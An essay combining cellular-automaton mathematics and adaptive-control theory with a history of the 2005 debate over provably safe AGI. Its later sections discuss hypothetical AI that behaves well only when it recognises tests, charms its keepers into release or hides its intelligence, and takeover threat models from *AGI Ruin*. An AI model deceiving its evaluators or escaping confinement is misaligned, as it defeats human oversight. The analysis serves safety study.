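The simplest interesting automata have a single row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). A cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a next state to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

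Under Rule 90 a cell becomes live if exactly one of its two neighbours is live. Under Rule 30 a cell's new state is the opposite of its left neighbour's if the cell itself or its right neighbour is live, and otherwise the same as its left neighbour's. Starting from one live cell, the two rules produce these rows:

```
          Rule 90      Rule 30
step 0   . . . . # . . . .   . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # . # . . .   . . . # # # . . .
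step 2   . . # . . . # . .   . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # . # . # . # .   . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # . . . . . . . #   # # . . # . . . #
```

Over a few hundred rows Rule 90 fills the page with triangles inside triangles. It looks like the kind of pattern one could discover only by running the rule, but it has a formula. The cell at time *t* and position *x*, counted from the starting cell, is

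$$a(t,x)=\binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

when t + x is even, and 0 when it is odd. The binomial coefficient in the formula is an entry in Pascal's triangle, and "mod 2" means 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one.

At t = 4 the positions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 correspond to the coefficients 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the two outer coefficients are odd, so only the cells at −4 and 4 are live, as in the last row above. The formula works because each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd when exactly one of them is odd, just as a cell in Rule 90 becomes live when exactly one of its two neighbours was live.

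The formula is also quick to evaluate. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, uses Édouard Lucas's theorem that a binomial coefficient "n choose r" is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *r* has a 1 in the same place in *n*. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the start after a million steps, *n* is 1,000,000 and *r* is (1,000,000 + 48,576)/2 = 524,288. This is 2^19, which has a single 1 in binary. A million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is live. The test compares two numbers of 20 binary digits, whereas running the rule that far would mean updating about a million million cells.

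So a pattern can look complex and turn out to be easy to derive, as the middle column of Rule 167 did in 2026. Andres Cicuttin had conjectured a formula in 2016 for the numbers that the column spells out in binary. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many conjectures language models can prove from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, includes a model's proof of the formula, which cost $7 and uses the same facts about odd binomial coefficients. Starting from a single live cell, the middle cell is dead at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and live at all others. If a complex system is one whose regularities nobody has derived, then the column was complex in 2016 and, with no change to the rule, was no longer complex by August 2026.

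### Rule 30

Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, middle and right cells, the new state is (*p* + *q* + *r* + *qr*) mod 2. Without the product *qr*, this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. Wolfram points out that you can find a cell in the column next to Rule 150's centre by writing the step number in binary and checking whether the number of zeros at the end is even or odd.

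In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30's centre column, starting from one live cell:

1. Does the column ever start repeating itself?
2. Are live and dead cells equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the *n*th cell take an amount of work at least proportional to *n*?

The third question is about irreducibility. Among the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are live, which suggests that the answer to the second is yes, but a trend over a billion steps might not last. Wolfram illustrates this risk with an example from number theory. A standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is too high in every case anyone has checked, and the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan believed it always would be. But mathematicians have proved that the estimate is sometimes too low, and that this first happens somewhere below 10^317.

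The questions still appear to be open in late 2026, although mathematicians have made progress on related ones. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that two adjacent columns determine the column to their left, and so every column further left. If both repeated, the whole left side of the pattern would have to repeat too, which is impossible because the pattern starts from a single cell.

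Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest way a column could repeat, which is to get stuck at 0 or 1. If the live cells at the start all lie within *w* places of the centre, the centre cell can keep its initial state for at most *w* + 2 rows, counting the first. No column becomes constant later either. This depends on the details of the rule, because under Rule 90 a start with two live cells, one on either side of the centre, leaves the centre dead for ever. Condrey did not settle whether a column could repeat with a longer period.

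Other results are further from an answer than they sound. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that if each starting cell is set by a fair coin toss, the centre cell is live with probability exactly one half at every later step. The prize question is about one particular start, and the paper notes that the theorem implies nothing about that start.

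Nersissian studied the diagonals that run parallel to the right-hand edge of the Rule 30 pattern. Each is periodic, and the eighth has an exact formula made of three binomial coefficients. But the periods grow without limit with distance from the edge, and finding a formula may be slow even if the formula is quick to use. The centre column crosses all the diagonals, so a separate formula for each diagonal does not help predict the column.

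Rule 30 is the best small example of what Loosemore had in mind, but it supports only a weak version of his premise. The rule fits in one line, yet after some forty years nobody has derived the behaviour of its centre column from it or proved that no derivation exists. Wolfram suspects that the column is irreducible, but admits that lower bounds on the computation required are very hard to prove and that almost all the known ones are weak.

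### Coarse-graining

Engineers rarely need to know the state of every cell. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, a 2004 paper by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, examines how much of an automaton's behaviour becomes predictable when some of the detail is ignored.

They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and sorted the possible blocks into a smaller number of types. Then they ran the original rule for *N* steps on every possible row of three blocks and noted the type of the middle block at the end. If the starting types of the three blocks always determined the middle block's final type, the result was a new automaton whose cells were blocks. If two rows with the same starting types produced different final types, they tried another way of sorting the blocks or another *N*.

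Under Rule 146, for example, a cell is live at the next step if it and both its neighbours are live, or if it is dead and exactly one neighbour is live. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and distinguished only between blocks that were entirely live and all others. The blocks follow Rule 128, under which a cell is live only if it and both its neighbours were live at the previous step, so live blocks soon die out unless the whole row is live.

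This follows from the original rule, under which three live cells in a row can only come from five live cells in a row. Long solid stretches therefore never form, and those present at the start lose a cell at each end at every step. A stretch of 101 live cells shrinks to three after 49 steps, regardless of the cells around it. The coarse description predicts what happens to every solid stretch, but not the random-looking pattern between them.

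Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, along with Rules 45, 106 and 154 and the variants of these four made by swapping left and right or live and dead cells. They could not tell whether these rules cannot be coarse-grained at all or whether their computers were too slow to search larger blocks.

The figure of 240 makes complex systems look more predictable than the individual cases do. A coarse description can leave out two kinds of detail. Some detail has no effect on what happens later, and leaving it out produces an automaton as complicated as the original. Other detail, as in Rule 146, affects the future of individual cells but not the aspect that the coarse description tracks. A simpler automaton can only come from leaving out this second kind.

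Rule 110 is the most important case, because it is universal. Using blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could only reduce the 64 possible blocks to 63 types. They also found a way to reduce Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell dies in one step. They counted a block of five cells as "live" only if it was 01010, a sequence that Rule 110 never produces and that can therefore occur only at the start. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) presents this as a case where Rule 110 becomes much simpler and predictable at the right level of description. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves called the result trivial, and it is trivial as a forecast, because it predicts only that no block will be 01010 after the start.

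### Proving what a system will never do

The result about 01010 is a much more interesting guarantee. We can prove it by checking all 128 possible rows of seven cells and finding that none produces 01010 in its middle five cells at the next step. The pattern therefore never appears after the starting row, whatever that row is, even though Rule 110 can carry out any computation and some questions about its future are undecidable.

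Castronuovo, Dennunzio and Margara (2026) proved many results of this kind in *Computing Functions Through the Orbits of Dynamical Systems*. They replaced some of the 0s and 1s in the starting row with variables such as *x*, *y* and *z*, so that every later cell holds a logical formula in those variables. Then they asked whether a rule can produce all 256 logical functions of three variables from a single start.

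Rule 250, which makes a cell live if either neighbour is live, can never produce "not *x*", because every later cell holds an "or" of values in the starting row. Castronuovo and colleagues set aside rules with simple algebraic limits like this and sorted the rest into 73 classes. They found that a suitable start produces all 256 functions in 32 classes, and that no start does in the other 41. The obstacles include "walls" that keep the variables from meeting and cases where different inputs merge and can never separate.

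Their work also shows that success in small trials may not extend to larger ones. Rule 156 can produce every function of three variables but not every function of four. Rule 30 has produced every function of up to five variables, more than four billion of them, and Castronuovo and colleagues conjecture that it can do so for any number of variables. They have not proved this, and Rule 156's failure at four variables is a reason not to assume it.

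Wilson's requirement that a Friendly machine's goals stay within set bounds had the same form as the guarantee about 01010. The examples show that complexity elsewhere in a system need not rule out such a guarantee. This removes one reason for thinking the task impossible, but it doesn't show that the task is feasible. A block of five cells is easy to define exactly, while nobody in 2005 could define as precisely what it would mean for a learning machine to keep its goals.

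### The edge of chaos

Loosemore's second premise relied on the view that systems of adaptive elements are frozen, chaotic or, in a narrow zone between the two, complex. If researchers could locate that zone from the rules alone, they could derive at least one kind of global behaviour from local mechanisms.

Christopher Langton, a pioneer of computer models of life, proposed a way to predict a cellular automaton's general behaviour from its rules in *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata* (1986) and developed it in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (1990). For automata whose cells are either live or dead, his parameter λ (lambda) is the fraction of the rule's outcomes that are live cells. When λ is close to 0, almost all cells die, and when it is near one half, behaviour is typically chaotic. Langton argued that systems able to store and transmit information, and so to compute,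 are most likely to be found near the transition between order and chaos.

In 1988 Norman Packard reported evidence that evolution leads automata towards the transition to chaos. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes them and adds random changes, to evolve automata for a simple task. The whole row had to turn live if more than half the cells were live at the start, and dead otherwise. This is hard for an automaton because each cell's updates depended only on nearby cells, up to three on either side, and not on the whole row. Packard found that the evolved rules gathered near the values of λ where he placed the transition.

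In *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993), Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield tried to repeat Packard's experiment and got a different result. Their evolved rules gathered near λ = 1/2. They explained that this should be expected because the task is symmetrical, in that swapping live and dead cells in the starting row should swap the answer. A rule with far more dead outcomes than live ones tends to go wrong on rows that are mostly live, and a rule with far more live outcomes tends to go wrong on rows that are mostly dead. They suspected that Packard's clusters came from details of his algorithm.

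Their work removed the main evidence that evolution drives systems to the edge of chaos, but left open whether some forms of computation do best there. In any case, λ is not a reliable guide to individual rules. Rule 90 and Rule 30 both have a λ of 1/2, because each has four live outcomes out of eight, yet Rule 90 has a one-line formula while Rule 30 has resisted analysis for decades.

### An adaptive controller

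The automata discussed so far never change their rules, but Loosemore's argument was about machines that adapt. Control engineers build such machines and often prove that they work. A very small example shows what such a proof can do and how it can mislead.

Let *y* be an error that a controller should bring to zero, such as the angle by which a balancing pole leans from upright. Left alone, the error grows at a rate equal to its size. The controller pushes back with a force *u*, which is the error times a gain *k*. Any constant gain above 1 would do, but suppose the designers don't know how fast the error grows, so they let the gain rise for as long as there is an error. With a prime for the rate of change, the system is

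$$y' = y + u,\qquad u = -ky,\qquad k' = y^2,\qquad y(0)=1,\; k(0)=0.$$

The gain records past errors and changes how the controller responds, and the equations are nonlinear, so the system has three of the four features on Loosemore's list: memory, development and nonlinearity. It is still possible to prove what it will do. The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction and can only fall. Here one can use

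$$V=\tfrac12 y^2+\tfrac12 (k-2)^2 .$$

The rate of change of V is yy′ + (k − 2)k′ = (1 − k)y² + (k − 2)y² = −y². So V starts at 2.5, never rises and never goes below zero. This keeps both *y* and *k* within limits, and the total of y² over all time is at most 2.5. The rate of change of *y* is limited too, so if the error *y* kept returning to some fixed size above zero, each return would add at least a fixed amount to that total, and the total would be infinite. Therefore *y* goes to zero.

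The final gain can also be derived without running the system. The quantity *y*² + (*k* − 1)² has a rate of change of zero, so it keeps its starting value of 2. On a graph of *y* against *k*, the system therefore moves along a circle of radius √2 centred on *k* = 1, *y* = 0. The error peaks at √2 when the gain passes 1, and the gain keeps rising until the error is gone, at *k* = 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

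Real motors take time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two stages, each of which follows its input with a lag of 0.4 time units, so that the force on the pole is *w*:

$$0.4\,v' = u - v,\qquad 0.4\,w' = v - w,\qquad y' = y + w.$$

Consider a fixed gain first. Looking for solutions that grow or shrink like e^(st) gives the equation

$$0.16\,s^3+0.64\,s^2+0.2\,s+(k-1)=0 .$$

The error dies out only if every solution *s* has a negative real part. For a cubic equation, the Routh–Hurwitz test requires all the coefficients to be positive and the product of the middle two to exceed the product of the outer two. The first condition gives k > 1, and the second gives 0.64 × 0.2 > 0.16(k − 1), or k < 1.8. A gain below 1 is too weak to make the error die out, and above 1.8 the pushes arrive so late that they make the swings larger.

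The adaptive gain *k* can only rise, and nothing stops it at 1.8. In a numerical solution from the same start, with *v* and *w* at zero, *k* passes 1.8 after about 0.8 time units, while the error is still growing. The error reaches about 2.5, and by the time it first crosses zero, the gain is above 6. The error then swings to about −4, which drives the gain up further, and each swing is wider than the last.

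In a 1985 paper, Charles Rohrs and colleagues drew engineers' attention to failures of this kind. They simulated adaptive controllers that others had proved stable, using systems with some fast dynamics that the designers' model had left out. A small persistent disturbance could make the controllers' gains drift until they excited these dynamics and the whole system became unstable. The proofs were valid, but only for models that omitted the fast dynamics.

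This supports Loosemore's advice, since a few seconds with a real motor would have exposed a problem that the proof did not. It is much weaker evidence for his premise, because a few lines of algebra predict the failure once someone writes down the lags.

The algebra also shows that the designers can fix this by capping the gain at 1.5, because the error then dies out even with the lags. If both lags have length τ, the upper limit on the gain is 1 + (2 − τ)(1 − 2τ)/τ, so a cap of 1.5 is safe for any lag below about 0.43. With lags of 0.5 or more, no fixed gain works. The designers don't need to know the lags exactly, but they do need an upper limit on them, which they can get only by measuring motors. Those measurements are easy. But a machine that forms its own concepts could depart from its designers' model in ways that nobody has thought to measure, and then the designers would not know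 which limit to look for.

### What complexity science has predicted

In the 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky had challenged the other side to name something useful that complexity theory had done, and Wilson wrote that nobody had answered with a real example. He thought the field had produced a lot of hype, a little interesting mathematics and very few theories that predicted anything in other subjects. He quoted a critic's remark that Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* would have been fine under the title "Fun With Graph Paper". He also admitted that his opinion came from the science press and that evidence could easily change it.

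Defenders of complexity science could cite successes. In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo turned the way ants find short paths into a method for planning routes, and engineers were using it well before 2005. The physicists' methods behind coarse-graining predict how quite different materials behave as they change phase. A critic can reply that the second example belongs to physics and predates complexity science. Defenders partly accept this. Some describe the field as physicists' ways of thinking applied to markets, networks and other things that physics departments used to ignore. That makes it hard to say which successes are the field's own.

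Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, has made a related complaint, that it is hard to tell what method complexity researchers share. They do not agree on the subject matter either. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known centre for complexity research, reserves the term "complex system" for things that encode their environment, such as genomes and brains, which excludes hurricanes, however intricate. By that definition any general intelligence is a complex system, but this does not establish whether anyone can derive its behaviour.

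The word "emergence" has caused similar trouble. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky objected to people who say that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon as if that explained it. He argued that we know no more about what intelligence will do after hearing this than we did before. *Emergence Spirals*, a reply written 18 years later, accepts that people can overuse the word but defends it as a way of recognising the same large-scale pattern in different materials. For example, eyes have evolved independently more than 20 times, from different components, but it makes sense to call them all eyes because of what they do.

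That is a fair defence of describing things at a higher level, and coarse-graining is a precise version of it. But a higher-level description is useful for prediction only once somebody has found which large-scale facts follow from which others, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did for the solid stretches in Rule 146. The reply instead offers a general cycle of disturbance and new equilibrium, which it applies to immune systems, the history of ideas and scientific discovery. Because the cycle fits so many things, it gives little idea of what any one of them will do next.

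One of its readers commented that distinguishing weak from strong emergence would have avoided much of the argument. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow from the parts and their arrangement even in principle, whereas everything that happens in a cellular automaton does follow from them.

Loosemore could have used Wilson's complaint to support his own argument. If decades of work have produced few ways of deriving a complex system's behaviour from its parts, that is some evidence that few such ways exist. But a field that makes few predictions is also a poor guide to which designs cannot be analysed. Loosemore's forecast that formal designs would fail was itself a prediction about a class of complex systems. The field's best-known attempt to predict from a system's rules where complex behaviour occurs, the edge of chaos, had lost its main experimental support 12 years before he made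 that forecast.

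## The case for understanding a design before building it

Loosemore's opponents only had to understand one design well enough to trust it, and did not have to show that people can derive the behaviour of every complex system. Yudkowsky and Wilson gave several reasons for thinking this possible. They also thought it necessary, because people might be unable to correct a mistake with a very capable machine.

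### Measuring lift

In the message that Loosemore answered in September 2005, Yudkowsky said he used Bayes' rule and expected utility together to measure how powerful an intelligence is, and compared this to measuring the lift of an aeroplane. He denied thinking that Bayes' rule was the mechanism of intelligence.

The delivery robot shows how such a measure works. When its two modules count the same picture twice, the robot calculates a 0.09 probability that the bridge is open, though the correct figure is 0.32. The ford has a utility of 4, which is higher than the bridge's at either probability, so the robot still takes the right route and loses no utility. If a flood lowers the ford's utility to −1, the bridge becomes the better choice, at about −0.2. But the robot calculates the bridge's utility as −3.7 and takes the ford, losing about 0.8 in utility. An engineer can work out both the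 error and the resulting loss without knowing how the modules work inside.

This is easy only because the example comes with the right prior and utilities. The standard for a general intelligence would be something like AIXI, whose choices nobody can compute, so engineers could only apply it exactly to small problems.

The history of flight partly supports Yudkowsky. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from published figures. They built a wind tunnel, measured about 200 small wings, and used the results to design their next glider. They learned to measure lift properly before they built a powered aeroplane, but they discovered that their figures were wrong by flying a complete glider. They could also count on small wings behaving much like large ones. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting the score of a whole mind from the score of a reasoning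 module, which is the gap Loosemore pointed to.

Goertzel later questioned the standard in a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute (*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, 2012). In a well-known argument for probability theory, the physicist Richard Cox assumed that different routes to the same conclusion must lead to the same degree of belief. Goertzel objected that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet this requirement. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science works better than faith because it is a closer approximation.

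Despite Goertzel's objection, the formula can still be used to score a machine that falls short of it. But his objection suggests that the best design for a slow computer may not be the one that most resembles the formula. For example, a delivery robot that spent an hour making all its beliefs consistent would deliver its parcels late.

### Keeping goals within bounds

On 20 September 2005 Wilson set out his position in twelve points. He agreed that it would be impossible to predict much more than a machine's goals, but he thought the goals would change in highly unpredictable ways unless the machine's designers strongly constrained them. He also distrusted confidence without a technical argument, because he believed people who feel sure something will work are usually wrong.

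Wilson called this approach structural verification, which means proving from the way a system is built that its goals will stay within certain bounds. He treated the choice of goals for the machine as a separate question. He was sceptical of Yudkowsky's answers to it but supported Yudkowsky's work on verification.

He thought verification was probably possible for designs with unlimited computing power. The open question was whether any practical design would allow it, and he knew of nobody else working on that. If the task turned out impossible, he would accept that people should build AGI with the best probabilistic methods they had, though it might make sense to enhance human intelligence first.

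The property is narrow, but it may depend on a large part of the machine. Suppose the delivery robot's goal is to hand each parcel to its recipient, and the designers store this goal where the robot cannot change it. The robot still has to learn what counts as a recipient, and after a year in which neighbours often take in parcels, its concept may have widened to "whoever opens the door". The stored goal is unchanged, but the robot would now hand a parcel to a burglar who opened the door. Wilson would count this as drift, since he cared about what the whole system aims at. His proof would therefore have to cover the machinery that learns concepts, where Loosemore expected most of the complexity to be.

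A proof also needs an exact statement of the goal. Goertzel doubted that anyone could define an everyday idea like safety precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. Wilson could reply that designers might prove that a machine keeps whatever goal it is given before they decide what the goal should be. But they would still have to state the goal in a form the proof could use.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) added that a proof might require a formal description of the physical world, although physics has no complete and consistent theory. That requirement is too strong, because the designers of the adaptive controller needed only an upper limit on the motor's lags.

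### Parts that combine predictably

Wilson agreed that the brain is a complex system and called it a "horrible mess". But he thought the brain had little bearing on a machine built for verification, because designers can choose parts that evolution did not. He wanted the system to be Bayesian from the ground up, which made it hard or impossible to use genetic algorithms and neural networks that rewire themselves, since these methods do not reliably obey constraints. He believed he had found acceptable replacements, but offered this only as a personal opinion.

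Control engineers already have a rule for combining parts safely. They call a component passive if it cannot give out more energy than it has taken in or had stored at the start. A spring and a shock absorber are both passive. If *V* is the stored energy, *u* the input and *y* the output, then V′ ≤ uy. Now connect two passive components in a loop. The first receives an outside signal *r* minus the second's output, and the second receives the first's output. Adding the two inequalities gives

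$$V_1'+V_2' \le (r-y_2)\,y_1+y_1y_2 = r\,y_1 .$$

The terms with *y*₂ cancel, so the whole loop is passive too, and engineers can use it as a component in a larger loop. This holds whatever happens inside the components, which may have memory, adapt, and be highly nonlinear. But the rule covers only certain connections. When one of the motor's two lags feeds the other, the chain is not passive, even though each lag is.

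A similar result exists for Bayesian parts. In 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how modules that pass messages to their neighbours can calculate the exact probabilities, provided that their connections form a tree, with no loops. Each module's message to a neighbour leaves out whatever came from that neighbour, so no evidence is counted twice. But many problems involve loops, and in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in such networks is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast on all of them as they grow.

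These examples show that Wilson's idea was sound, since a system can be predictable even when its parts are complex inside. They also show that to get this predictability, the designer has to give up some ways of connecting the parts or some speed.

The investor Steve Jurvetson described a similar trade-off in MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006). He wrote that designed systems are predictable and easy to reuse, but had so far solved only simple problems. Evolved systems can be robust and well adapted, but nobody may understand their inner workings. His example was a program evolved by the computer scientist Danny Hillis, which sorted numbers well but had mysterious code.

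Wilson wrote in 2005 that he was working on a practical demonstration, which would take some time. In 2010 Goertzel said that nothing the institute had made public came as close to a provably Friendly AI as GOLEM, his own design, which needed far too much computing power to be practical. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* predicts that any real machine based on the institute's future theories would have to differ greatly from them, and adds that the proof of Friendliness might be wrong. The most general AI systems today are large trained networks, which nobody assembled from parts with such guarantees.

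### The danger of trial and error

In October 2005 Loosemore suggested giving small artificial minds different kinds of motivation and watching how they behaved in simple virtual worlds. In *Loosemore's Proposal*, Wilson (2005) thought this resembled experiments Goertzel had long favoured, but considered it absurdly unsafe. He wrote that anyone who tried to find a stable, Friendly motivation system by trial and error would probably get everyone killed.

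He did not explain in that message why small experiments would be so dangerous. The fullest version of the argument came 17 years later, from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*:

- A machine that is capable enough to kill everyone, and has the wrong goals, will do so. Nobody can then learn from the mistake.
- Researchers can safely experiment on weaker machines, but must then rely on what they learned still being true of much more capable ones.
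- Some problems may appear only in capable machines, or may come back after researchers have fixed them in weaker ones. An example is a machine that behaves well in order to deceive its makers.
- Stopping at weak machines does not remove the danger, because somebody else will eventually build a stronger one.

Yudkowsky thinks people would work out reliable methods within a hundred years if they could try as often as they liked. He would also settle for much less than proof: a powerful AGI that did its job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. By 2022, then, the argument about having only one chance no longer depended on Wilson's demand for structural verification and required only some good reason to expect the first dangerous machine to leave survivors.

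Bayes' rule shows how deception limits what tests can establish. Suppose a new machine is equally likely to have good goals or bad ones. With good goals it passes every test, and with bad goals it has a one in ten chance of failing each test. After 50 passes, the probability that its goals are bad has fallen to about 0.005. Now suppose that one in twenty machines with bad goals can recognise tests and behave well during them. The probability after 50 passes is then about 0.05, and further passes can never bring it below 0.047. To lower it further, researchers need another kind of evidence, such as evidence from inspecting what the machine is computing.

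People can hide problems from tests too. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a hypothetical software company that pays its developers to reduce the error rate. If the company counts only reported errors, the developers can earn the money by making the program fail silently.

*AGI Ruin* allows for one way to learn about such problems early, by deliberately provoking them in weaker machines. For this to work, researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, make each one appear in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked in stronger machines. Yudkowsky thinks this sounds hard, but he doesn't estimate how many problems this approach would miss, and the case against testing depends heavily on that number.

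Proof does not avoid the difficulty either. A valid proof about an AGI could rest on a false assumption, as the proofs about adaptive controllers did. The designers might discover this only when they ran the machine, and they would have no more chances to get it right than designers without a proof. The best protection is to check the assumptions on weaker systems first, but that again raises the question of whether weaker systems are a good guide.

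### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took the argument to a wide audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it.

The second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". Programmers write the training procedure for a modern AI, not the rules by which it answers a question. The procedure gradually adjusts billions of numbers in a network so that its output scores better. Programmers can read every number, but nobody chose what any of them should do, and the programmers may not know why the finished network behaves as it does. The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* warns that such systems violate many of the usual assumptions about human inventions.

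Loosemore could have written much of this in 2005. Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept his stronger claim that such knowledge is out of reach for every design. They agree with much of his description, but not with his conclusion that researchers should build complete systems and study them. They conclude that nobody should build a superhuman system with anything like current methods.

These conclusions conflict only if the systems that researchers need to study are dangerous. Both are compatible with experiments on a machine that cannot escape or do much harm. The two sides disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from such experiments about the next, more capable machine.

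### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it anywhere, so he reconstructed one from four premises and answered each:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced.
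- Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift away from them. Goertzel replied that human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust.
- An AGI above a certain level is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it, which he called a hard takeoff. He thought this possible, but not until a machine had very obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be somewhat gradual.
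- A hard takeoff will probably end in disaster unless the machine has a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no firm view on this. He thought the odds would depend on features of the machine that people would identify by experimenting with early AGIs.

Goertzel pointed out that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. If each of the last three premises has a 50 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in eight, which is far from "very probably". But nobody would board an aeroplane with a one in eight chance of crashing, so the one-chance argument would still matter even if Goertzel is right that "very probably" is too strong.

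Goertzel proposed building early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. People would then develop a theory from the results and use it to decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He also argued that delay is harmful, since an advanced AGI could help to cure diseases that kill people every day.

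The plan depends on gradual progress, which would let researchers find most failures in machines too weak to do lasting damage. But there would still be a first machine capable of taking over. Gradual progress makes the step from the last safe test to that machine smaller, which helps much more if behaviour changes smoothly with capability than if new behaviour appears abruptly. In 2010 neither side had a general learning system on which to check which of these happens.

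*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger et al., 2015) argues for starting small. Critics of plans to confine an AGI often say that the AGI could charm its keepers into releasing it, or hide how intelligent it was. A system at the level of a baby could do neither. This is a good reason to think that early experiments can be safe, and it answers, at least for the early stages, Wilson's remark that trial and error would probably get everyone killed. *AGI Ruin* is about the later stages, when the system has learned enough to do both.

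The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of both sides. In Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. If one could, he doubted that a provably Friendly design would do much to constrain it, especially if a small, secretive team produced the design. He still expected machine intelligence to transform the economy quickly and to end up with values that people today would dislike, but he thought trying to prevent this through a world government would be worse.

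Goertzel and Joel Pitt developed the alternative to proof in 2012. They thought it implausible that anyone could be nearly certain how minds far more capable than ours would behave, so they listed nine ways to make a good outcome more likely. These included teaching an AGI ethics through practice and example, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, and keeping its early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

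They also recommended against copying human motivation closely. People with unchecked power often abuse it, and nobody knows how a human-like motivation system would change in a much more intelligent mind with a different body. This counts against Loosemore's preference for staying as close as possible to the human design.

Goertzel and Pitt admit that they cannot estimate how much their nine methods would help. A method that cuts the risk from 50 per cent to 5 is far more useful than one that cuts it to 49. Their last recommendation, to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later, also depends on a comparison of risks. They fear that if careful researchers wait, cheaper technology will let careless ones build AGI first by brute force. Yudkowsky also expects less careful groups to catch up, but he thinks this shortens the time available to solve the problem and does not make an early attempt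 safer.

### Loosemore's many weak constraints

Loosemore later argued that the right kind of complexity would make a machine safer. He made the argument in a 2014 paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, and posted a version online for discussion in 2015 as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The "nanny" is an imaginary AI, programmed to make people happy, that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

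Loosemore thought only one kind of machine would do this. It would store its goals as explicit statements, reason about them logically, and treat its conclusions as beyond question, even when everyone told it it was wrong. He argued that such a machine would have made equally absurd mistakes throughout its development, and so would never have become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which many simple units keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. No single constraint decides the outcome. The machine's motives would work in the same way, so the idea of helping someone would be tied to thousands of others, such as consent, pain and honesty. A plan to drug people against their will would conflict with so many of these that the machine would reject it. Loosemore admitted that nobody had built a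 whole AGI this way, but he counted the seven billion people then alive as working examples. He accepted that there would be no mathematical proof that such a machine would behave well, but thought it could still be more reliable.

Whether he was right depends on how the constraints fail. Suppose 101 of them vote on a plan, and each is wrong one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a hundred million. Now suppose that one situation in a hundred is so unfamiliar that each constraint is wrong nine times in ten. The majority will then almost certainly be wrong, so the machine fails about one time in a hundred overall, and adding constraints does not help. A machine that becomes much more capable than its teachers will keep meeting unfamiliar situations in which all its constraints are unreliable for the same reason.

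Readers of the 2015 essay raised a different objection. They argued that a machine programmed to maximise a flawed definition of benevolence may understand that its programmers meant something else and still have no reason to care, because its goal is the definition it was given. Loosemore answered that the designers could make it check its plans with them, and that it would have to ask before doing anything to their brains. That would prevent the disaster in the example. But a check that always decides whether a plan goes ahead is a single point of failure, which he wanted to replace with many weak constraints.

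The most careful criticism came from Kaj Sotala, who had earlier helped make the institute's case. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), he agreed that the literal dopamine drip story was very unlikely, because a machine that misread its instructions so badly would write a sonnet when told to move a block, and would fail its tests long before it became powerful. He also conceded that learning complicated human concepts might be fairly easy.

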